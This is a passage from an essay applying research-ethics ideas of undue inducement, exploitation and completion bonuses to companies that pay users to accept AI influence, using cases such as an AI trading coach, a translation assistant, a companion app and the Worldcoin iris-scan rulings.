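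Nobody has threatened Marta, and if she refuses, she will be as well off as she was yesterday. People usually worry that an offer like hers is an undue inducement, which American research regulations call "undue influence." Writers on research ethics have used the two terms for at least four different problems.

### Four problems with one name

A reward can change what a person thinks the risks are. Marta has read that one user in ten loses $4,000. If she wants the $1,000 so much that she persuades herself the warning is about careless people and her own risk is closer to one in a hundred, the program she thinks she is agreeing to is much safer than the real one. This affects her consent because she has a distorted understanding of what she is permitting.

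She could also judge the risk correctly and take it when she shouldn't. By the app's figures, the average user loses $400 in trades and receives $1,000. But suppose that among people who have had a gambling problem, four in ten lose the $4,000. Their average loss is $1,600, so they can expect to end up $600 poorer even after the payment, and a relapse may do them far more harm than that. If Marta is one of them, knows the figures and accepts anyway, her decision is probably bad for her. Her consent may still be valid, since competent people are entitled to make bad decisions.

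If the app turns away anyone with a history of gambling problems, the $1,000 may tempt her to hide hers. Largent and Fernandez Lynch describe two research participants who hide such facts. Ashley conceals a past cancer to join a trial of a treatment that can greatly increase her risk of another cancer. Brian conceals that he is already in a different weight-loss study, which doesn't endanger him but spoils the researchers' data. Largent and Fernandez Lynch count both as cases of undue inducement, partly because participants often can't tell which exclusions exist to protect them. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* raises a related worry about people who "overvolunteer" by joining several studies at once. Someone who signs up for three paid trading coaches could spend an hour a day on a habit that each company tested at only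 twenty minutes a day.

A company that asks an honest question and gets a false answer is less to blame for what follows. But if it offers $1,000 and checks eligibility with a single tick box, it should expect lies. Largent and Fernandez Lynch would rather make lying harder than reduce the payment, and suggest objective tests, closer screening and registries of participants. The investment app could ask permission to check a new user's bank records for payments to casinos.

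The remaining problem is that someone who doesn't want to agree may not be able to refuse the reward. Marta might understand the risks and expect to come out ahead, but distrust the company and hate the idea of software working on her habits, and still find $1,000 impossible to turn down. Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026) argue in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* that the debate has largely overlooked this possibility because most writers treat undue inducement as a problem about risk. A clearer warning might correct a distorted view of the risks, but it wouldn't help someone who already understands them and can't say no.

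### What independent review rules out

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued in *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004) that a trial cannot involve undue inducement if it meets the basic ethical requirements for research. His definition, which Largent and Fernandez Lynch quote at length, requires all four of these conditions: someone offers a person a thing she wants, the offer is excessive or irresistible, it makes her judge badly, and her bad judgment exposes her to a substantial risk of serious harm.

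Independent review is supposed to eliminate the last of these. Before a board approves a study, it must find that the investigators have minimized the risks, and that the benefits to participants or the value of the knowledge outweigh the remaining risks. The board may not count payment as a benefit. So even a participant who joins an approved study for the money, without thinking, has joined one that a reasonable person could have joined without pay.

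Largent and Fernandez Lynch illustrate the point with Cate, who would rather stay indoors after a blizzard. If it is reasonable for her to shovel a neighbor's driveway for free, it is still reasonable when he offers her $1,000. If she has a heart condition that could make shoveling fatal, a large offer might lead her to risk her life, but the danger comes from the shoveling.

They think Emanuel goes slightly too far, because a board approves a study for a population and can't examine each person's life. For the money, a concert pianist might join a trial that carries a small risk of numbness in the fingers, or a devout Jehovah's Witness might join a study that requires a blood transfusion. Even then, the inducement may not be undue, since the pianist may have decided with a clear head that the money matters more to him. People also weigh pay against danger when they join the army or the fire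 service. An outsider often can't tell whether someone who made a hard choice was confused.

Largent and Fernandez Lynch report that the philosopher Joan McGregor rejects Emanuel's definition. She considers only its first part necessary and calls the others too vague or unnecessary. She would define undue inducements as coercive offers, so that the rule against them protects poor people with few alternatives. Her definition may describe well what worries people about Ines, but it gives no reason to object to the offer made to Marta, who has good alternatives.

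Emanuel's conclusion depends on a review that most AI products never get. That doesn't make every large payment for accepting AI influence suspect. A company that pays someone $1,000 to receive vocabulary reminders has not unduly induced her in Emanuel's sense, even if no board has reviewed them, because the reminders don't seriously harm anyone. But without a review, a company can't assume that its influence is equally harmless. The company, or preferably someone independent, has to decide, as a review board would, whether it would be reasonable for the people receiving the offer to accept the influence without payment.

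For the trading coach, the answer is no. An unpaid user would lose $400 on average and gain only a habit of trading, and the program produces no knowledge that might justify the loss. A smaller bonus would not help. At $200, one user in ten would still lose $4,000, and the average user would end up $200 behind. A better remedy is to make the program safer, for instance by having the coach stop all trading once a user has lost $100. The company could then keep the bonus at $1,000.

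Marta's consent may still be valid even if the answer to the board's question is "no". Roofers can consent to their work, though hardly anyone would do it unpaid. A well-informed person with $20,000 in savings and no history of gambling might reasonably accept a one-in-ten chance of losing $4,000 in return for $1,000. A failed test means that nobody has ruled out serious harm, so the quality of each user's judgment matters much more than it would in an approved trial.

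### Does payment make people ignore risks?

The evidence on whether large rewards cause bad judgment is mostly reassuring but limited. *Research exploring monetary incentives for recruiting and retaining participants* covers 145 studies of payment in trials, only 17 of which looked at outcomes related to ethics, such as whether payment compromised people's decisions.

Largent and Fernandez Lynch describe several of the earlier studies. Cynthia Cryder and colleagues found that when researchers offered more money, people thought the study was riskier and spent longer reading about its risks, perhaps because they took the high payment as a warning. Other researchers found no connection between payment and perceived risk. The findings on lying are less reassuring. In John Bentley and Paul Thacker's work on hypothetical studies, higher payments seemed to make people more willing to hide activities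 that the rules forbade. But Al and colleagues cite later research in which larger payments did not increase deception.

In an experiment published in 2021 and described in Physician's Weekly, Scott Halpern and colleagues tested real payment offers in two clinical trials that were already recruiting. One trial compared ways to help people with depression stop smoking, and the other tested a program to get hospital patients walking. The researchers randomly assigned each person a payment before that person decided whether to join.

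| Trial | Payment offered | Agreed to join |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking (654 people) | $0 | 22% |
| | $200 | 36% |
| | $500 | 47% |
| Walking (642 people) | $0 | 45% |
| | $100 | 48% |
| | $300 | 43% |

Payment more than doubled enrollment in the smoking trial and had no clear effect in the walking trial. The increase alone doesn't show undue influence, since an ordinary wage also gets people to do things they would not do for free. Halpern and colleagues tested whether money made perceived risk matter less by asking people to rate each trial's risk on a ten-point scale and estimating the statistical interaction between payment and perceived risk.

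For example, suppose that without payment, 40 percent of people who see little risk in a study agree to join, compared with 25 percent of those who see a lot. The odds of joining (the share who agree divided by the share who refuse) are 0.67 in the first group and 0.33 in the second, so seeing a lot of risk halves the odds. If a payment raises enrollment to 60 percent and 43 percent, the odds become 1.5 and 0.75. Seeing a lot of risk still halves them, so the interaction odds ratio is about 1. More people join, including more of those who see a lot of risk, but risk deters people as much as it did before. If the payment instead brought enrollment to 40 percent in both groups, risk would no longer deter anyone, and the ratio would be 2.

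Halpern and colleagues decided in advance to rule out undue inducement if the upper end of the confidence interval for this ratio was below 2. It was 1.15 in the smoking trial and 0.99 in the walking trial. Payment also had no significant effect on how risky people thought the trials were, how long they spent on the risk sections of the consent form, how well they understood the trial, or how coerced they felt. They concluded that regulators should relax restrictions on payment in low-risk trials.

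In *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, an editorial published alongside the results, Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021) welcomed the data but doubted that it settled the question. A study of this design can show only that an effect is smaller than some margin, and the acceptable size of that margin is an ethical question. With a margin of 2, there is undue inducement if high perceived risk cuts unpaid enrollment from 40 to 25 percent while paid enrollment stays at 40 percent, but not if unpaid enrollment falls only to 26 percent. It is hard to see why one percentage point should make that difference.

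This objection is stronger against the margin than against the results. Halpern and colleagues report that they would have reached the same conclusion with margins as low as 1.6 in the smoking trial and 1.8 in the walking trial, and the upper limits of 1.15 and 0.99 would seem to meet even stricter margins. Someone who thinks even a slight weakening of caution is too much could reject any of these margins, but would have to explain why.

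Ngo and colleagues also point out that bioethicists don't agree on a definition. Halpern and colleagues tested whether payment changes how much perceived risk affects a decision, while others worry that payment changes the perception itself. Halpern replied, in MDedge's *Study finds paying people to participate in clinical trials is not unethical*, that "an ounce of data is worth a pound of conjecture." The finding that payment did not significantly affect perceived risk partly addresses this worry, although failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than ruling one out.

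For AI products, the most important limitation is that neither trial was very risky. Fewer than one in ten people saw any risk in the walking trial, so it could hardly test whether money makes people overlook risk. Nearly half saw some risk in the smoking trial, so it is more informative. But a review board had approved both trials, and nobody had designed the consent process to sell anything. A company that profits when users accept might place a $1,000 bonus in large type above a pale gray warning, and Halpern's results can't show that users would still weigh the warning properly.

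The company could find out by copying the experiment. It could randomly offer new users of its investment app nothing, $200 or $1,000, and ask them before they decide how likely they think they are to lose $4,000. If the typical answer is 10 percent at every level of payment, the bonus is probably not distorting users' view of the risk. If the answer falls to 4 percent among users offered $1,000, many of them are accepting based on a mistake that the company knows about.

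### Would a cap on rewards help?

A reward could distort people's judgment and still leave most of them better off. The economist Sandro Ambuehl separated these two effects by paying students to eat insects.

The main experiment in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (Ambuehl, 2024) offered 671 American undergraduates either $3 or $30 to eat insects such as mealworms and mole crickets. They knew the amount was random, so they could not take the higher one as a sign that the insects were worse. Most then chose between two six-minute videos, one giving reasons to try the insects and the other giving reasons to refuse. After deciding whether to eat each species, the students received the insects in containers and had to look at, touch and smell them. Then they stated the lowest payment they would now accept to eat them.

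This last step reveals mistakes. A student who agreed to eat a cricket for $30 but wanted at least $45 after handling it had made a decision that cost her $15, while one who would have done it for $10 had gained $20.

The higher payment did bias what people wanted to hear. The share who chose the encouraging video rose from 81.2 percent at $3 to 88.7 percent at $30. Ambuehl shows that a rational person with limited time would do something similar, so the shift is not enough to establish the self-deception that critics of large payments predict. When the payment is small, the worse mistake is to agree to something awful, so it makes sense to look for reasons to refuse. As the payment grows, a mistaken refusal forfeits more money, and it makes more sense to look for reasons to accept. If Marta reads three favorable reviews of the trading coach before she looks for a critical one, that alone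 doesn't show that the bonus has distorted her judgment.

To judge whether a cap on payment would help, Ambuehl added up everyone's gains and losses at each level of pay. People disagree about how to weigh a loss to one person against a gain to another, so he left the weight open. Let *α* be the weight on losses, between 0 and 1, and 1 − *α* the weight on gains. If total gains are *G* and total losses are *L*, it is better to allow an offer than to forbid it when

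(1 − *α*)*G* > *αL*, which means *α* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

A cap allows the low payment and forbids the high one, so it is justified only if *α* is small enough to make the low payment acceptable and large enough to make the high one unacceptable. The invented totals below show how this works.

| Offer | Total gains | Total losses | *G* / (*G* + *L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pay | 50 | 30 | 0.625 |
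| High pay | 600 | 100 | 0.857 |
| High pay with much larger losses | 600 | 900 | 0.400 |

With the totals in the top two rows, the weight on losses must be at most 0.625 to justify allowing the low payment and at least 0.857 to justify forbidding the high one. No weight meets both conditions, so a cap can't be justified, even though total losses are more than three times as large at high pay. Someone who gives losses a very high weight should forbid both offers. If the high payment instead produced the totals in the bottom row, any weight between 0.400 and 0.625 would justify a cap, including 0.5, which counts gains and losses equally. A cap therefore makes sense only when gains are smaller relative to losses at high pay than at low pay.

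In the insect experiment, the upper bound for allowing the $3 offer was 0.183 and the lower bound for forbidding the $30 offer was 0.915. This means one would have to count a dollar of loss as less than 25 cents of gain to allow the small payment, and as more than ten dollars of gain to forbid the large one. The small payment served students worse, since about a fifth of choices at $3 were mistakes, against just under a tenth at $30. Ambuehl repeated the calculation in several ways, allowing for noisy answers and for the possibility that the payment or the videos had influenced the students' later valuations, and still found no case for a cap.

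A second experiment gives more reason for concern. German students could accept between €20 and €80 for taking a 50 percent risk of losing €100. First they chose between a "Bold Advisor," a program that sometimes recommended the gamble when it would fail, and a "Cautious Advisor," which sometimes advised against it when it would succeed. When the payment rose from €30 or less to €70 or more, the share choosing the Bold Advisor rose from 29.7 to 47.4 percent. After hearing the advice, students in the low-pay rounds put their chance of avoiding the loss at an average of 48.9 percent, close to the correct 50. In the high-pay rounds they put it at 56.6 percent, a distortion of risk perception that Ambuehl says rational inference can't explain.

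The distortion did little damage to the students' decisions by their own standards. Ambuehl later offered them lotteries with the same odds, described plainly, to see which gambles they would rather have avoided. Just under 20 percent of decisions were mistakes at low pay and slightly more at high pay, but the gains were much larger at high pay, and the totals again did not support a cap. But in the version where losers also forfeited their payment, the bounds were fairly close (0.605 and 0.386), and the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.084). A follow-up with 348 students, in which some losses came only after three months, did not support a cap either.

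These results are good evidence against a general limit on rewards, at least for students facing modest stakes, but much weaker evidence that a particular acceptance is valid. Ambuehl's test lets one person's gain offset another's loss, which is appropriate when choosing a rule for everyone. But if Marta agreed because the bonus led her to misjudge the danger, the profits of nine other users don't make her acceptance valid. Ambuehl leaves autonomy and consent to future research.

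An AI coach is also harder to judge in advance than an insect. The students could learn most of what they needed to know by handling a cricket for a minute. Marta has no similarly quick way to learn what six months of coaching will do to her habits, so a company can't easily measure her mistakes as Ambuehl measured the students'.

### The argument for keeping incentives small

Al and colleagues accept most of this evidence but still want a limit. They don't think payment usually distorts people's view of the risks, and they would deal with lying through better screening. They worry about people who don't want to take part but can't resist the money.

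They distinguish three kinds of payment by what justifies each. Reimbursement covers a participant's expenses, compensation pays for her time and inconvenience, and an incentive is anything extra that researchers offer to get her to agree. They think only incentives need to stay small, and they tentatively suggest a limit of 100 euros.

Al and colleagues think payment becomes a problem for consent when it overcomes a strong reason to refuse, such as distrust of the researchers. They don't claim that money generally makes consent involuntary, since people voluntarily work for pay and a little reluctance is normal. To tell the cases apart, they use the philosopher John Christman's idea of authenticity. A decision is not really a person's own if she would feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to make it. This test doesn't depend on risk. Even if all of Marta's trades made money,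 she might still feel that the company had used the reward to get her to agree to something she never wanted.

The problem is real, but a limit of 100 euros does not solve it. Six months of coaching at twenty minutes a day comes to about 60 hours. If the investment app pays Marta $15 an hour for her time, $900 of the $1,000 is compensation and only $100 is an incentive, which is about what Al and colleagues would allow. Yet she finds $1,000 just as hard to refuse whatever the company calls it. Al and colleagues admit that compensation and incentive can be hard to tell apart, but defend the distinction because different justifications for a payment raise different objections. The distinction sensibly explains why a company owes someone money, but how hard the offer is to refuse depends on the whole sum and on the person considering it.

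Halpern's trials also give some evidence about whether people can resist large payments. At $500, about five times the suggested limit, 53 percent of the people considering the smoking trial still said no. Payment also had no significant effect on how coerced people felt. These results suggest that sums of this size don't overwhelm most people, though some of those who said yes may have been unable to refuse.

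Al and colleagues propose looking for those few by comparing regret and dropout at different levels of payment. Suppose the investment app offers $100 to 500 people and $1,000 to another 500. At $100, 200 accept, and a month later 16 of them (8 percent) say they wish they had refused. At $1,000, 350 accept and 70 (20 percent) regret it. If about 200 of those 350 would also have accepted $100, and they regret accepting at the same 8 percent rate, then 54 of the other 150 (36 percent) regret it. These extra acceptances are therefore more doubtful than the overall rate of 20 percent suggests.

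The company would still need to ask why people regret accepting. Someone who lost money on a trade may wish she had refused the bonus, even if she doesn't think it overpowered her. Dropout is even harder to interpret, because a person who needs to stay enrolled to collect the money may remain in a program she hates. Of the 150 extra users, 96 do not regret their decision. A limit of $100 would protect the other 54, but people who are content with the bargain would each receive $900 less. The company could instead offer a week in which anyone may cancel the coach and keep part of the bonus, although someone who can't resist the full amount might not cancel.

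Al and colleagues reply that a trial differs from paid work because participants let others use their bodies, so their agreement needs to be especially voluntary. It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends to a trading coach. A program meant to change someone's habits is more intrusive than most office work, but it puts nothing into her body, and she can delete it. The case for a demanding standard of voluntariness is stronger when an AI system tries to change something a person would find hard to restore, such as her sobriety or her trust in her family.

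They also argue that large incentives would mainly attract poorer people, who would then bear more than their share of the burdens of research. The evidence from patients does not support this. Halpern and colleagues found no sign that payment attracted people with lower incomes more strongly, and Al and colleagues acknowledge that finding. Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*, reanalyzed the same experiment and found that incentives were associated with smaller gaps in enrollment between Black and White patients, though race is not a measure of income. However, healthy volunteers who take part in trials professionally are mostly poor. That is true at current payments, and nobody knows whether higher ones would attract wealthier volunteers or more poor ones. Even if the arrangement as a whole distributes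 burdens unfairly, each person in it might still have given valid consent.

With so little data, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Al and colleagues recommend caution until someone shows that large incentives are harmless. Ngo and colleagues think that people who want limits may have to provide a usable criterion for when a payment is undue, and Halpern agrees. Halpern and Ngo's position seems stronger in medical research, where boards have already screened out unreasonable risks and low payments have drawbacks too. An AI company that pays for acceptances has usually had no such screening, and it can run a randomized test of its own bonus more easily than a hospital can, so it is reasonable to expect the company to produce evidence that its bonus is harmless.

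### Cryptocurrency for iris scans

In 2025, authorities in Brazil and Kenya ruled on cases in which many people had accepted cryptocurrency for having their irises scanned. Tools for Humanity, the company behind the Worldcoin project, used the scans to create digital identities. Neither case was about AI influence, but the authorities had to consider whether people who took the reward had validly consented.

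Iagê Miola, a director of Brazil's data-protection authority (ANPD), recounts the Brazilian case in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD* (2025). In January 2025, the authority's head of enforcement ordered the company to stop giving cryptocurrency or any similar payment for World IDs created from iris scans in Brazil. The company appealed, and the board upheld the order in February. Brazilian law requires consent to be free, informed and unequivocal, and the board thought the payment interfered with the first two. Miriam Wimmer, the director who reported on the appeal, noted that many people seemed not to know the scan would create a global digital identity, which strengthened her view that they had agreed only for the money.

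Wimmer connects the reward with what people understood. Someone who knows what a scan is for may have several reasons to accept it, including the payment. If she has no idea what it is for, the payment is probably her only reason. That inference is sensible, but it leaves open whether the same payment would invalidate the consent of someone who fully understood the purpose.

The Brazilian order was also preventive, not a final ruling that paying people for biometric data makes their consent invalid. The authority wanted to avoid harm that might be serious or hard to repair while it continued to investigate, and Miola stresses that it could still find the consent valid.

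Emanuel's argument suggests an objection to stopping the payments. If it is reasonable to give an iris scan for nothing, being paid for it does not make it unreasonable, and if it is unreasonable, the authority should have stopped the scans instead. This is a good objection if the worry is about risk, but it is less convincing if the worry is that money overcomes people's reluctance to be scanned. Stopping the payments protects those people while still letting anyone who wants a World ID get one.

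Kenya's High Court went further in May 2025 in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), a case brought by several civil-society organizations. Judge Aburili held that the consent was not free, specific or informed, and said that offering cryptocurrency for biometric data raised concerns about whether people had agreed voluntarily. The court ordered the destruction of the data the companies had unlawfully obtained.

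But the companies had done more wrong than offer tokens. Their disclosures were vague or insufficient, and the people operating the Orbs often installed the app and accepted its terms on users' behalf. Users haven't consented to terms that someone else accepted for them, even if no reward was offered. The companies had also started collecting data without registering as the law required, had not carried out the required assessment of the effects on privacy, and had carried on after the regulator told them to restrict their processing. We therefore can't infer from the judgment whether consent would have been valid if the companies had offered the same tokens honestly, explained the terms clearly, and let users accept them themselves.

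The next stage of the Brazilian case is useful to anyone reviewing a bonus offered by an AI company. In March 2025, Tools for Humanity told the authority that it had separated the payment from the scan. Staff at the scanning sites would no longer discuss the cryptocurrency, and users would have to install a separate mini-app to claim it and would receive it gradually as they used the service. The company also wanted to justify the scans as fraud prevention instead of relying on consent. Miola voted to reject both changes. He reasoned that users would still get paid for their scans, and that the authority had ordered the company to end the payment, not just separate it from the scan. He also thought that a company should not switch to a new legal ground while the old one was under investigation unless circumstances had genuinely changed.

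The investment app could try the same thing by paying Marta $1,000 for "being an active member" and turning on the trading coach only for active members. She would face the same choice as before, but the label would make it harder for her to see what the company was paying for.

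## Fair terms and the cost of refusing or leaving

A person can understand a bargain, accept it freely and gain from it, yet still get unfair terms. Suppose Rosa has just moved to a country whose language she doesn't speak, and her son falls ill. A translation assistant normally costs $10 a month. When its software detects that she is in an emergency room, it withdraws that price and instead offers her a month of translation if the assistant may spend the next year persuading her to buy from its sponsors. The company expects to earn $240 from this. Rosa reads the terms and guesses, correctly, that the persuasion will cost her about $240. She accepts because she would have paid $500 to talk to the doctors.

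### How a good deal can exploit someone

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of another person. It can harm its victims, as slavery does, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that philosophers have given more attention to deals that benefit both sides. In a standard example, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is far better off than without water, but worse off than at a fair price. Similarly, Rosa ends up $260 better off than with no translation, but $230 worse off than if she had paid $10.

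Explaining why the price is unfair is harder. An unequal split of the gains can't be the reason, since Rosa gains slightly more than the company does. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she takes 99.9 percent of the gains, so by that standard she would be exploiting the seller.

Wertheimer compares the actual price with the one people would pay in a competitive market where neither side lacked information or faced undue pressure. At that price, neither takes special advantage of the other's poor judgment or desperate situation. Locke similarly thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sells for 100. By this standard, the company exploits Rosa because it charges her 24 times what it charges users who aren't in an emergency room.

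Wertheimer's test is harder to apply when a permission has no market price, as with most permissions to influence people. A reviewer can at least check whether the company offers the same terms to users who are not in trouble. The account also needs a rule for which kinds of pressure count. For example, someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, but the seller can fairly charge her the normal price or even a little extra.

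Some philosophers use other tests of unfairness. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder ask whether the weaker party's basic needs are met, and Hillel Steiner asks whether the stronger party gains because of an earlier injustice. Steiner's test seems too lenient, because it implies that the company doesn't exploit Rosa if her trouble is only bad luck. A rescuer who demands a stranded traveler's entire fortune takes unfair advantage of him, even if the traveler's own poor planning left him stranded.

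### If the company could have offered nothing

Nobody would blame the company if it had never done business in Rosa's country, although she would then have been worse off. So it seems odd to condemn it for a deal that helped her. This puzzle rests on what philosophers call the nonworseness claim, that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than leaving them alone if one has a right to leave them alone, both sides agree and benefit, and nobody else suffers. Wertheimer discussed the claim, but *Wage exploitation and the nonworseness claim* points out that he rejected it.

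One response is to accept the claim and conclude that people who sell generators at inflated prices after a storm deserve less blame than they usually get.

The philosopher Joe Horton draws a different lesson, using a case that Muñoz recounts in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*. Bob needs $1,000 for treatment to save his eyesight. A stranger will give him the money only if he works in a sweatshop for 100 days, sixteen hours a day, which comes to about 63 cents an hour. Horton argues that refusing to deal with Bob would also be wrong, because it is wrong to withhold help that costs nothing. Bob's labor is worth much more than $1,000 to the stranger, who could therefore offer him shorter hours and decent conditions and still break even.

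Muñoz objects that a break-even deal isn't always available. His own solution is to deny that a wrong act must be worse than a permissible one. For example, someone might be able to save one or two children from a collapsing building, but either rescue would crush both her arms. She may refuse because the injury is so severe. But if she accepts it, saving only one child would be wrong, because saving both would injure her no more. Yet saving one child is surely no worse than saving none, which is permissible.

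Either reply counts against the company charging Rosa $240. It makes a profit at $10, so it could have helped her without losing money. Even if the expense of serving her country would have justified staying away, it doesn't justify that price once the company is there.

Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation’s grounding problem*, argues that unfair terms are not wrong if the person accepting them validly consents. The owner of a watch worth $75 may sell it for that price or give it to a neighbor, so it would be strange if he couldn't also agree to sell it for $20. People can even consent to purchases that harm them, such as cigarettes. On this view, mutually beneficial exploitation is wrong only if the consent is invalid, for example because of fraud, coercion or pressure that interferes with deliberation.

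One could reply that the watch's owner wants his neighbor to benefit, whereas Rosa doesn't want to enrich the company. Ferguson answers that it's unclear why people should be able to give up a fair price for generous reasons but not for selfish ones.

Wertheimer can say that Rosa consented and was still wronged, while Ferguson would say that if she really consented, the terms did not wrong her. This disagreement matters less for judging an acceptance than it might seem, because neither thinks bad terms alone make consent invalid. But Ferguson also observes that one side often gets such terms through fraud or coercion, so a very lopsided deal is a good reason to look closely at how the company obtained the acceptance. For example, if the hospital owed Rosa an interpreter and gave her this app instead, the condition would be a threat to withhold something she was entitled to.

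A lawmaker has a different decision to make, which is whether to ban exploitative deals. A ban can leave vulnerable people with nothing, but it may get a customer better terms when the customer has no other seller to turn to and the seller would still profit at a lower price. Rosa's company, for example, would presumably go back to charging $10.

### When people get too little

Largent and Fernandez Lynch think research payments are more often too small than too large, and that review boards worry about overpaying when they should worry about underpaying. They cite a 2005 review of 467 paid studies in which the total payment ranged from $5 to $2,000, with a median of $155. The review board at one Harvard-affiliated institution states in its policy that it often suggests paying healthy volunteers less than the investigators proposed, to reduce "financial coercion."

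Largent and Fernandez Lynch compare research with day labor. A poor person may take risky work that a richer person would refuse, but nobody concludes that day laborers should earn less. They would therefore accept any offer of payment unless someone gives a clear and persuasive reason against it. They add that low pay slows useful research. In one set of 787 cancer trials, 18 percent either closed because too few people enrolled or had less than half the participants they needed after three years or more.

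Their moral argument is better than their evidence about how common underpayment is. A payment of $155 may be generous for one blood sample but too low for a week in a hospital. Like Emanuel, they rely on a review board having already found the risks reasonable.

A Kenyan malaria study shows how researchers can set a fair rate of pay where people have few alternatives. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* (Chi, Owino and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers infected healthy volunteers with malaria and kept them in a residence for up to 25 days. They paid each volunteer about $20 a day, based on minimum-wage guidance and earlier consultations with community representatives. Most of the volunteers interviewed a year or more later were very satisfied, and one asked where else she would have found the money.

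Her gratitude is weak evidence that the rate was fair, because someone with no other income might be just as grateful for $5. The wage benchmark is better evidence. Chi and colleagues also warn of "ethics dumping," in which researchers move studies to poor places because small payments attract people there. An AI company could do the same when testing a persuasive companion app. If it pays testers $2 a day in one country and has to offer $15 in another, wage differences may explain part of the gap, but the company should have to justify the rest.

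### What a free service pays for

Al and colleagues distinguish between paying research participants to reimburse their expenses, to compensate them for time and inconvenience, and to give them an incentive to join. In the survey mentioned earlier, *Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement* (Largent, Grady and colleagues, 2012), 98 percent of respondents thought it acceptable to reimburse healthy volunteers and 94 percent to compensate them, but only 58 percent to offer them an incentive.

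A company that gives people a free or discounted AI service in return for accepting its influence pays them in kind. This can count as compensation, since international research guidelines allow researchers to compensate participants with free health services or educational materials. It counts as reimbursement only if it covers a cost of taking part, such as the mobile data the app uses.

Most discounts look more like incentives. Suppose an assistant takes $8 off its monthly price for anyone who accepts sponsored suggestions. One user sees five suggestions in a month and another sees 300, but both save $8. The discount doesn't depend on how much time the suggestions take or how annoying they are, and the company offers it beforehand to get users to agree. A credit of five cents per suggestion would be closer to compensation, paying the first user 25 cents and the second $15, although it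 would also reward people for seeking out more influence.

A company might reply that it is offering users a product in exchange for their permission, rather than paying them. That is a reasonable way to describe a free chatbot, but it brings back Wertheimer's question of whether the exchange is fair.

Whether a payment is compensation or an incentive matters most when a user leaves. A user who has put up with a month of suggestions has earned any compensation for that month, so the company shouldn't take it back. The company has a stronger case for attaching conditions to an incentive, though research guidance limits those conditions too.

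### Payment held back until the end

When payment depends on finishing a study, a research participant loses money by withdrawing. The American office that oversees human research recommends paying people for the part of a long study they complete, because delaying payment until the end could unduly influence their decision to withdraw. The Food and Drug Administration says payment should build up as the study goes on, but accepts a small bonus for finishing if it isn't large enough to keep people in a study they would otherwise have left. In the survey by Largent, Grady and colleagues, 84 percent of respondents were concerned that completion bonuses might compromise the right to withdraw.

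Suppose a company pays people $300 to use an AI coach for 30 days. The table shows how much money a user gives up by quitting, depending on how the company pays.

| Quits after | $10 a day | $9 a day and $30 at the end | $300 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Day 10 | $200 | $210 | $300 |
| Day 20 | $100 | $120 | $300 |
| Day 29 | $10 | $39 | $300 |

Refusing at the start costs the same under all three plans, so the method of payment doesn't affect how free the user is when she first accepts. By day 20, it greatly affects how free she is to quit. With daily pay, quitting then means giving up $100 for ten days of coaching she won't receive. If the company pays only at the end, she loses $300, including $200 for days she has already completed.

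Suppose that by day 20 she dislikes the coach so much that she would give up $150 to be rid of it. She quits if the company pays her daily, but stays if it pays her at the end. If she stays, the company's records show thirty days of use. But she used the coach for the last ten days because of how the company paid her, so those days aren't evidence that she agreed.

If the total payment is *T*, the program lasts *N* days and the company holds back a share *b* until the end, quitting after *d* days costs the user *T* − (1 − *b*)*Td*/*N*. For a 30-day program that pays $300 and holds back a tenth, quitting after day 20 costs $300 − $180 = $120. A reviewer can use this formula to see how quickly the cost of leaving falls under a company's terms.

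Holding back some of the money can be justified. *Fair payment and just benefits to enhance diversity in clinical research* gives the example of a trial whose results are useful only if participants attend all three visits, and accepts a higher payment for the last visit but not withholding the entire amount. An AI company could make the same argument for a modest bonus if it were studying how habits form over a month, but not if it simply wanted its users to stay.

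The date of payment doesn't matter as long as people who leave keep the money they have already earned. The Kenyan volunteers received a lump sum when they left the residence, but the researchers calculated it by the day, so someone who went home after fifteen days received about $300. *A pneumococcal controlled human infection model in Malawi* describes a study that pays about $10.50 after each of eight visits, whether or not the participant finishes.

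*A Multilevel Network Peer Intervention*, a study of university students in China, openly relies on loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. Students who leave early forfeit later payments of about $2.83 each but keep what they have already received, so the scheme is close to daily pay despite the theory behind it. The diabetes study in *A Manual of Procedures* is stricter. It pays $200 only to people who attempt every part of the study and return three monitoring devices. The researchers have an obvious reason to want the devices back, but requiring people to attempt every part means that someone who withdraws halfway through gets nothing.

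### Streaks, credits and companion histories

AI products seldom pay users $300, but many make people lose something they have built up if they leave. A streak, the count of consecutive days on which someone has used an app, works like payment at the end. A user with a 200-day streak loses the whole count if she skips one day. The loss isn't financial, and plenty of people enjoy streaks and would ask for one. But an app can give her much the same encouragement by keeping a permanent record of her 200 days and letting her pause. Her return on day 201 is then better evidence that she wants to be there.

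The cost of losing loyalty credits is easier to measure. Suppose an assistant gives a shopper $2 a week in credits for accepting sponsored suggestions, but she can't spend the credits until week 50 and loses them if she switches the suggestions off. After 40 weeks, switching the suggestions off would cost her $100, made up of the $80 she has earned and the $20 she would have earned by week 50. If the company let her keep what she had earned, it would cost her $20.

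A companion app's stored history is different because the user created much of its value. Leo has talked to the same companion for fourteen months, and its history includes his divorce, his jokes and his late father's name. The company now adds sponsored persuasion and says it will delete the history of anyone who refuses. Refusing would cause Leo a loss that a new user wouldn't face, and he didn't share any of that history on the understanding that he would have to accept persuasion to keep it. European data-protection law gives people a right to a copy of data they have provided, but a file of old messages won't recreate the same companion in another app.

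The company can measure how much the prospect of losing their history affects whether users accept. It could tell a random half of 2,000 long-standing users that refusing means losing their history, and tell the other half that they will keep it either way. If 850 people in the first group accept and 500 in the second, about 350 of the 850 acceptances (41 percent) depend on the threatened loss. The company should then restore the choice to everyone in the first group. Habit may also keep people like Leo from leaving, even when they can't name anything they would lose.

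### Charging people who refuse

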